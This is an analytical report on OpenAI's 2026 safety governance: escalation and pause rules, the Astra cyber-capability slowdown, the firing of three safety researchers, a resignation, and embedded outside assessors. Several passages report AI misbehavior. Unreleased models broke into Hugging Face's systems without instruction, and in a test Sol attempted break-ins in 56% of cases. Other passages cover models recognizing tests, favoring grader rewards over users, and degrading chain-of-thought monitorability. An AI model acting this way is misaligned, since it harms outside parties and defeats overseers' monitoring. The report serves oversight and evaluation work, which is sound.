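OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. An automated system now alerts safety, security and research staff to dangerous behavior by a model. For the most serious alerts, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

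On paper, this gives ordinary staff more direct power over an experiment than the Safety Advisory Group has over a launch, because staff do not need to persuade an executive first.

The company also isolated its test environments more strictly and moved employees to security, safety and alignment work. It required monitoring for all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused new model training for two weeks and deactivated the unreleased model.

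Later announcements suggest that OpenAI kept working on these promises. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a November post on "Control Room", a way to track and stop AI workloads. The same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The protections for research and internal use would cover models like the one that did most of the damage in July.

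### The Astra slowdown

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident. Axios first reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

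On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that the safeguards were now good enough for a launch. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which OpenAI based on the July incident and ran with the usual safeguards off, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

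Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The system card came out within days.

#### What the slowdown says about the new structure

About a week after the Financial Times reported that the Preparedness team had ended, OpenAI's tests identified a severe danger and the company slowed its work. The Next Web noted the sequence but did not claim that the events were connected. OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

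The episode is good evidence that OpenAI could still test for catastrophic risks in August. It is weaker evidence that the new structure works, because a week is too short to design new tests, and the staff almost certainly relied on methods and expertise from before the change. Better evidence would be how well the three leads handle a danger that the old team never prepared for.

The slowdown also tested the objection to Glaese's double role. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had been very costly and had delayed frontier research. It also moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, so other research had to wait longer. If executives responsible for research always put progress first, they would be expected to resist these decisions. Since the decisions went ahead, either those executives did not resist or someone above them overruled them.

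However, OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful that month. It had just admitted that its models had attacked another company, House Democrats were demanding answers, and a British regulator was watching. It would be a harder test of the merger if safety staff found a less dramatic risk shortly before a launch, when nobody outside the company was paying attention.

#### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

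The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of models at the critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI had not published such an update by 7 August, and it did not stop all work on Astra. It paused the work that fell short of its new security rules and let the rest continue. OpenAI could argue, on a reasonable reading of the text, that those rules were the critical standard and that work meeting them was permitted. But a company writes such rules in advance so that it doesn't have to decide what is safe enough while an important model is waiting, and OpenAI was still working out the standard when it needed it.

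Some outside experts thought the rule should have applied even earlier. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reported in July that they believed the models in the Hugging Face incident may already have crossed OpenAI's own red line. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "high", one level below critical. It evidently did not rate the unreleased model that did most of the damage as critical either, because it later called Astra the first model to receive that designation.

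The experts had a serious case, since those models had broken into a real company's systems without being told to. But one successful attack is not enough to reach the critical level, which refers to many hardened systems or to new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The framework does not specify how many systems are enough or how hardened they must be, so the Safety Advisory Group has to decide.

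## October and November 2026: firings, a resignation and outside assessors at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Two days later David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches, announced that he had resigned. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation.

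In November OpenAI signed agreements for four outside groups to examine its models and tests from inside the company. Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement in October. These assessors can do some of the independent checking that a separate safety team might otherwise do, and a lab loses less by disbanding its team if they can do more of it.

### The dismissal of three researchers

The three researchers were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Journal reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

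Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside groups that analyzed it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and co-led its work on safety cases.

All three had also worked on "monitorability", the degree to which a model's reasoning can be checked for signs of misbehavior. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. People or other programs can read these steps and sometimes catch the model planning something it should not do. The check stops working if training makes the steps misleading or if a new design moves the reasoning out of readable text. At OpenAI, Korbak had investigated why models like Astra had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models readable.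 No launch depended on Balesni's project, and its success could have ruled out designs that would make a better product.

#### The open letter

On 8 October Korbak and the other two published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they described as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety. They denied working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about a secret technique behind Astra. They wrote that they had no motive to leak the technique, because the article had damaged their own efforts to reach an agreement on limits between companies.

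The researchers give different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

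Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had permission to access it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them outside the company, checked with his managers, and discussed the project with board members and top executives. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

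Balesni therefore shared some materials, and Wang opened a message not meant for her. They say the sharing was authorized and the opening was an accident, so the dispute is largely about what the rules allowed at the time.

#### OpenAI's reply

In a post on X on 9 October, OpenAI wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

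OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke, or whether those policies existed in writing when they acted. The researchers may not know the full case against them either. They wrote that colleagues were repeating a rumor about a shared board-level memo, and that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Without these facts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the firings were justified. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals for legal reasons, and OpenAI might also be protecting the secrets it says the researchers mishandled. The researchers' account is more detailed than OpenAI's and so easier to disprove, which makes it somewhat more credible, although they chose what to include. OpenAI could settle much of Korbak's case without revealing any secrets by publishing its policy on outside collaborators, with the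 policy's date.

秦 reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but thought the judgment of such a drastic step depended heavily on the kind of information involved.

#### The chilling effect

The researchers worried most about the people who remained. They wrote that if behavior that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

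They named no current employee who had stopped speaking up, so the claim is hard to check. It is still plausible, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. A researcher who does not know which conversation with METR got Korbak fired will probably talk to METR less. Clear rules would reduce this problem, and the letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

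The researchers and OpenAI agreed, at least in public, that monitorability was at risk. The letter quoted "Jakub", evidently chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as saying that it was fragile and getting worse. OpenAI is therefore less likely to have fired the researchers simply for holding that belief, but the two sides may still have disagreed over how far the researchers should go in organizing other companies to protect monitorability.

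### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson, by contrast, worked on the transparency of OpenAI's safety practices for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to 秦. He therefore knew more than almost anyone about release testing and the written rules that govern it.

On 3 October Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had left OpenAI. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" there (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

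#### The argument against trial and error

OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson accepted that the company had thrived this way. But he argued that the method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", since a company cannot learn from an error until it has made one. He added that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable, and cited the break-in at Hugging Face. If both points are right, a method that worked for early chatbots will eventually produce a failure too severe to accept.

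The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that Robinson therefore wants frontier labs to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. Nuclear operators and airlines have to show that a system is safe before they run it, investigate near misses as well as accidents, and let the people at the controls stop it without asking a manager.

The Hugging Face incident fits this argument well. Staff had noticed misbehavior weeks before the break-in, and a company that took near misses seriously would have investigated it at once. The model that did most of the damage had not been released, so monitoring customers' use of it could not have provided a warning.

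Trial and error has worked better in other cases. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of ChatGPT within days. Before launch, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but its formal test results looked good. Running the same tests more rigorously might not have helped, because none of them measured flattery. Nuclear engineers also know far more about how a reactor can fail than AI researchers know about their models, and they learned some of it from accidents. Robinson's case is therefore strongest for dangers that a company cannot reverse by withdrawing a model. The company needs exploratory safety research as well as discipline to deal with these dangers, because staff can only follow a procedure for a hazard that somebody has identified.

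#### Launch pace and culture

Robinson alleged that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. Mark Chen had described the same pace in July, and his solution was to put safety under research. Robinson thought the main problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule or law. He blamed in particular its confidence that it can fix problems as they arise.

This conclusion is more credible coming from someone who wrote OpenAI's rules, since he might have been expected to defend them or ask for more. It also implies that giving safety teams a different manager would not be enough. But culture and structure are hard to separate here. Executives choose the launch dates, and if they gave testers more time, staff would probably become more careful without changing their beliefs. Robinson's complaint is about release testing, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI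 gave its exploratory researchers enough freedom.

#### Reactions

OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, which does not answer the claim that the problem is the method of improving them after each failure.

Other reactions were mixed. Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and wrote that people should take notice when someone like that decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside. Matias is a friend, and he was judging Robinson's character more than the argument. According to 秦, one reader thought the essay was the best of its kind because it treated safety as a practical subject with an existing literature. Another wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't settle whether their criticism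 of launch schedules is right.

### Why assessors wanted to work inside the labs

Outside groups had tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4, often shortly before launch. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the developer's own staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by questioning the finished model. And models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave in use.

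METR had already tried a broader approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals regardless of product launches, so its assessors were not tied to launch schedules the way most safety staff inside companies are.

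In September Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman promised on the 12th that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to break this promise.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, but that an independent evaluator could study that information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

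Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

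The first major result came three weeks later from METR, which had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic (12 August to 29 October) with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

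METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. The subject of the work was exploratory, since it concerned the pace of AI development and no product depended on the answer.

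METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redaction, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That right prevents a company from making an incomplete report look complete. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgment about which is correct.

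### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI had set out its own conditions in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the terms, which differ considerably between agreements.

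| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved employees |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
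| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own software for analyzing model internals |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run and expects to do a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

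Apollo has the most ambitious plan. Six of its employees will work at OpenAI for four months and try to establish that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each finding would cover a weakness in the others. For example, a model might pass every test because it recognized the tests, but records of its ordinary internal use could still reveal subversion.

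#### Redaction, delay and conversations with staff

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a sort of right it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

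OpenAI's protocols also include periods of "responsible disclosure", during which an assessor holds back a finding so that the company can act on it. Such delays are standard for security flaws because early publication would help attackers. But delaying a finding about poor monitoring could also let OpenAI launch a model before the public learned of the problem.

The rules on conversations are stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can publicly say that OpenAI declined. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

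These rules protect OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but they also prevent a worried employee from speaking to Apollo in confidence unless the company has already approved the contact. After the October dismissals, many worried employees would probably not try.

#### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Its staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks of access starting in early December. They can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused, but they cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction covers the kind of case that made people want embedded assessors, since an internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging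 Face.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

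Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for choosing good groups without being forced to, but shared the view that the agreements fell short of the promise. His view seems right. The fears in the October letter came partly true. OpenAI kept working with METR but gave the assessors narrower access than Altman had promised. However, the program is a pilot, and Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

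### A new role for the Safety and Security Committee

The agreements also gave more work to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, they first try to resolve it through Transluce's contact at the company. The dispute can then go to executives and the committee, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

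This opens a route to the board that avoids the research organization. Since July, safety staff who disagree with OpenAI's researchers have had to appeal to a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Directors will now also hear from people whose careers do not depend on that executive. This will matter only if the committee reads the reports and acts on them, and much of its work is not public.

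### What assessors can and cannot replace

Outside assessors are well suited to checking a company's claims. They can repeat a test, look for failures that the company's monitors missed and judge whether the evidence supports a safety case. An internal team can do this too, but its managers can reassign its members or cut its budget. OpenAI can end an agreement with METR, but METR would still exist and could tell the public.

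The outside assessors can also disclose things that employees cannot. Tom Cunningham's colleagues at OpenAI and the scientists at DeepMind had to follow their companies' publication rules, and nobody outside learned which findings their managers had held back. METR and Apollo have an explicit right to say that something is missing and how much it matters. They may therefore be better for disclosure than an internal team without that right.

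Outside assessments are a poor replacement for a long research program. Six weeks is enough to examine a set of tests, but the Superalignment team had planned to work for four years on methods that did not yet exist. Outside groups can do some such research. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo showed that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader rewards over what users ask for. But each such project needs the company's permission and access to its models. None of the four agreements covers the broader questions that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied, such as digital sentience or what governments should do.

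Assessors also have little influence on how researchers design a model from day to day. The best time to prevent the sycophancy problem, for example, was while researchers were choosing the reward signals. An assessor with a fixed subject and a list of approved contacts is unlikely to take part in that discussion. Goodfire comes closest to having this influence, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and Goodfire may find it harder to criticize the people it is helping.

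Good outside assessment also depends on people inside the company. METR needed someone at OpenAI who understood the Hugging Face incident, knew which records existed and could explain them. Korbak did that job until OpenAI dismissed him, and whoever does it next will have to decide how freely to talk.

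## What happens to exploratory research inside teams that ship products

None of OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors covers years of open-ended research, so much of that work still depends on how a lab treats its own staff. Since 2024, labs have moved many of the people who do it into teams that also work on product launches. Economists and organization scholars explained decades ago how such a move could displace research, and people in similar jobs at technology companies have described some of the same pressures. But researchers who work closer to the product may also have more influence on it.

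### Measurable tasks crowd out the rest

A researcher on a product-aligned team may have to do both release testing and exploratory research. A manager can count the tests finished before a launch, but may not know for years whether the research was good. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer can measure only one of a worker's tasks. Their main example was a plan to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

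The argument needs only a little algebra. Let t₁ be the effort a worker spends on testing and t₂ the effort spent on research. In the simplest version, the cost of effort to the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, because an hour of either task is equally tiring. The employer pays α₁ for each unit of testing and α₂ for each unit of research. Leaving aside the fixed salary and the risk of measurement errors, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

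α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

One more hour costs the worker C′(t₁ + t₂), whichever task it goes to. The worker will therefore do some of both only if

α₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) = α₂.

The worker will do both tasks only if the last hour spent on each pays the same. If testing pays more, the worker will move hours from research to testing until no research is left. If the employer cannot measure research at all, it cannot reward it, so α₂ is zero, and α₁ must also be zero for the worker to do both. A company in this position that wants the same person to do both tasks should therefore pay a fixed salary, with no extra reward for testing.

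Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy working up to a point, so they still work under a fixed salary. Up to that point, they don't mind how they divide their time and will divide it as their employer wishes. This describes many salaried researchers reasonably well. But labs also reward people with promotion, praise and computing power for their next project. Managers who give these mainly to people who helped with a launch are raising α₁, even if they never pay a testing bonus.

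The result changes if one task makes the other easier. A researcher who tests a new model may notice strange behavior worth studying, and someone who understands deception may write better tests for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that rewarding the measurable task is more attractive in such cases. How much testing crowds out research therefore depends partly on whether the two help each other or only compete for researchers' time.

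Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many tasks between two equally able people. When the two supply different amounts of effort, the employer should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other those that are easiest to measure. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. This is a fairly direct argument for a separate exploratory team, but it assumes that the employer can group tasks freely, and some tasks can't be separated. A factory worker paid by the piece, for example, can always trade care for speed. Testers could do the same even if the researchers moved to another team, because a manager can count completed tests more easily than judge how hard someone looked for an unexpected danger.

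#### Evidence from responsible-AI staff

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019, before the reorganizations at the frontier labs. The interviewees worked on "responsible AI", which covers subjects such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Most had trouble showing the effect of their work, and many had to translate it into standard product measures such as clicks or new users. They also said that product teams with short timelines ignored measures of long-term results. Eleven did the work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some could not get credit for it in their performance reviews.

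Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found much the same problem when they interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Their companies set "North Star" metrics, headline numbers that whole teams tried to improve, which usually measured revenue or product use. James, a former intern, had to look for proof that slowing a product down would save more money than it cost, but he never saw anyone find proof that concrete. Another interviewee, Dave, had once been told that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics a North Star metric.

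These accounts fit the theory well, but they come from people whose jobs differ somewhat from those of exploratory safety researchers. Rakova and colleagues excluded anyone whose role was solely research, and Ali and colleagues mostly interviewed people who were trying to change products. Both groups found some participants through referrals from earlier ones, which tends to bring in people who know each other. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, for reasons that included confidentiality agreements and legal advice. The interviews are therefore good evidence that metrics can crowd out long-term work at a technology company, but they cannot show how often this happens to exploratory safety researchers at a frontier lab.

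### Near returns crowd out distant ones

A company could keep drifting toward product launches even if it stopped rewarding them. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploring new possibilities from exploiting what an organization already knows how to do. Returns from exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive, and often benefit a different part of the organization from the one that funded the work.

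A tester who finds a jailbreak before launch may see engineers fix it that week. The team learns that testing works and gets better at it, which gives it more reason to test. Someone studying how to supervise systems that do not exist yet gets no such feedback. March argued that these advantages build on themselves, so an organization that learns from experience tends to improve at exploitation and neglect exploration. This can happen even if nobody decides to cut research and each step looks sensible at the time. He thought the process could be effective in the short run but "self-destructive in the long run".

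March also warned against the opposite mistake of only exploring. Organizations that do this put resources into experiments but gain little from them, and end up with too many undeveloped ideas. A separate safety team that never influences a model would have this problem.

March used a computer simulation to study how people and organizations learn from each other. Fifty simulated people held beliefs about 30 features of the world, some right and some wrong. The organization also had official beliefs, which he called its "code". In each round, people adopted some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifted toward the beliefs of people who were right about more features than it was. Eventually everyone held the same beliefs, some of which could still be wrong.

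March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. Organizations usually ended up knowing more when their members adopted the official beliefs slowly, because those beliefs could be updated only from members who still disagreed with them. They knew the most when members conformed slowly and the official beliefs were updated quickly.

This supports part of each side's case. Researchers who join a product group may soon adopt its view of which problems matter, and then they have less to teach it. But their disagreement is of little use if the people making decisions never hear it. March's simulated organization had no budgets, rival companies or launch dates, so it cannot show where a lab should put its safety staff, but it does suggest judging a merger partly by whether researchers still disagree with their new colleagues a year later and whether anyone acts on what they say.

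### Launches interrupt long projects

Even a manager who values exploratory research may have to assign the researchers to help with every launch. This leaves them less time for exploratory work and fewer long stretches in which to do it.

A hypothetical team of ten people does both release testing and exploratory research. The company launches a model or a major update every four weeks in a 48-week working year, and everyone spends three weeks testing each one. The 12 launches take 36 weeks of testing, which leaves each person 12 weeks for research. That adds up to 120 person-weeks across the team, but nobody gets more than one week in a row.

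Suppose instead that three people do only exploratory research. They have 3 × 48 = 144 unbroken person-weeks, which is 20% more research time than the ten people who do both jobs get. They can also take on projects that need months of continuous attention.

| Invented arrangement | Research time per year | Longest unbroken stretch | Testing time per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people do both jobs, launch every four weeks | 120 person-weeks | 1 week | 30 person-weeks |
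| Three people do research only, seven others test | 144 person-weeks | 48 weeks | 21 person-weeks |
| Ten people do both jobs, launch every eight weeks | 300 person-weeks | 5 weeks | 30 person-weeks |

The last column shows the downside of a separate team. If the three researchers come from the original ten, only seven people remain to test, and each launch gets 30% less testing time during its three-week window. The seven can use the free week between launches to prepare better tests, but the company would have to hire three more people to keep the old amount of testing.

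The result also depends on how often the company launches. In the last row, launches come every eight weeks, about OpenAI's pace in the summer of 2026. The ten people then have far more research time than the separate team of three, and it comes in five-week stretches. So a lab might protect more research by spacing out launches than by moving people between departments. Spacing out launches is harder than changing a reporting line, because executives would have to give up some speed against competitors.

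Interruptions can take up more research time than the table shows. If each researcher needs two days of every free week to remember where the project stood and restart the experiment, the 120 person-weeks shrink to 72. Other projects would lose much less, since a long training run can continue while the people who started it test something else. A lab could also limit the loss by rotating which two or three people skip each launch.

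Reorganizations also interrupt research. James told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses during his three-month internship. He could not access knowledge from earlier work that might have kept him from repeating projects others had tried. Other interviewees depended on personal relationships with product teams, which a reorganization could break. Ali and colleagues linked the constant reshuffling to "Agile" development, a popular way of managing software projects that relies on small tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction. This approach would hurt a project that needs two years, though it may suit a team adding features to an app.

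These accounts make the mechanism believable, although Ali and colleagues did not measure how long projects lasted or how many people abandoned them. The invented figures show only how large the effect could be under simple assumptions. Labs do not publish how their safety researchers divide their time, which would be the most useful data.

### The manager who owns the deadline and the objection

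At most of the companies Ali and colleagues studied, product managers controlled the time and money ethics staff needed. They decided, for example, whether a team could collect new data to replace a faulty set. They were rarely hostile. One former employee said that colleagues liked her suggestions but felt they had to "get to launch". A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team when it got in the way of somebody's product.

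A manager in this position, like Mia Glaese at OpenAI, has to weigh a visible delay against a harm that may never happen. Even a conscientious manager may therefore approve too many launches, especially since a researcher who objects usually cannot prove that anything will go wrong.

Someone who raises an objection also takes a personal risk. Dave left his company because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before a launch and had to tell everyone to stop. He thought he would have no protection and was not senior enough to make that decision. A company that relies on people like him to object will probably hear fewer objections than it should.

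The same conflict can affect exploratory research long before anyone objects to a particular model. Suppose a researcher wants to study whether a promising training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. A manager who is counting on that method for the next model has a reason to give the computing power to somebody else. If that happens, the experiment is never run, so there is no result to suppress, and outsiders would find the manager's influence almost impossible to detect.

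A separate reporting line helps only if it leads to someone able and willing to act. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had access to executives and the board but could not stop a launch. Rakova and colleagues describe a conference workshop where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups made a stronger proposal, which was to let people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, veto a system without being overruled for commercial reasons. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support is unsurprising. They also did not say how a company would operate if so many people could stop its work.

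### What researchers gain from being close

The staff who complained about product teams generally did not want to leave them. When Rakova and colleagues asked about an ideal future, most interviewees imagined responsible-AI reviews before every release, built into the ordinary work of product teams. Ali and colleagues heard good reports of projects in which ethics staff joined at the design stage, when their suggestions could still change the product. When reviews came late, teams had to scramble before the deadline. These findings are consistent with Mark Chen's argument for moving OpenAI's safety teams under research. One interviewee, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

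Integration could lead to more product changes even if it reduces the amount of research. In another invented example, a separate team makes five useful findings a year, and the product group adopts each with a probability of 20%. On average, the team changes the product 5 × 0.2 = 1 time a year. A team inside the product group makes only two findings a year, but each has a 60% chance of adoption, so it changes the product 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times on average. With two findings, the inside team produces more changes than the separate team whenever its adoption rate is above 50%.

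Nobody has measured these rates at a frontier lab. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organization did not carry out. So companies commonly ignore outside findings, but the survey does not give the share of recommendations they ignored.

The calculation also gives every finding equal value. A team inside a product group will probably find problems that can be fixed before the next launch. One of the separate team's five findings might be that a whole type of model is unsafe. That would matter far more than several small fixes, but it would be much harder to get the company to act on it. A company that judges research by counting changes to its products would undervalue that finding.

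#### Learning from human feedback

The best example of safety research entering products is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the answers people prefer. It made chatbots much better at following instructions.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) credits applied alignment research of this kind with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. One of the papers it cites for this is an early demonstration of learning from human preferences, published in 2017 and co-written by Jan Leike, later of Superalignment, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, among others. A similar method later helped create one of the most widely used products in the world, which few people could have guessed at the time.

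This history shows how much safety can gain when research reaches a product. It also makes it hard to argue that a lab should separate its alignment researchers from the people who train its models, since the method could not have improved ChatGPT without the people training the model.

But this history is weaker evidence for putting exploratory researchers on product teams. The early work came out five years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT deadlines can't have shaped it. A company could instead take the history as a reason to let researchers explore freely and then make sure that product teams follow their work.

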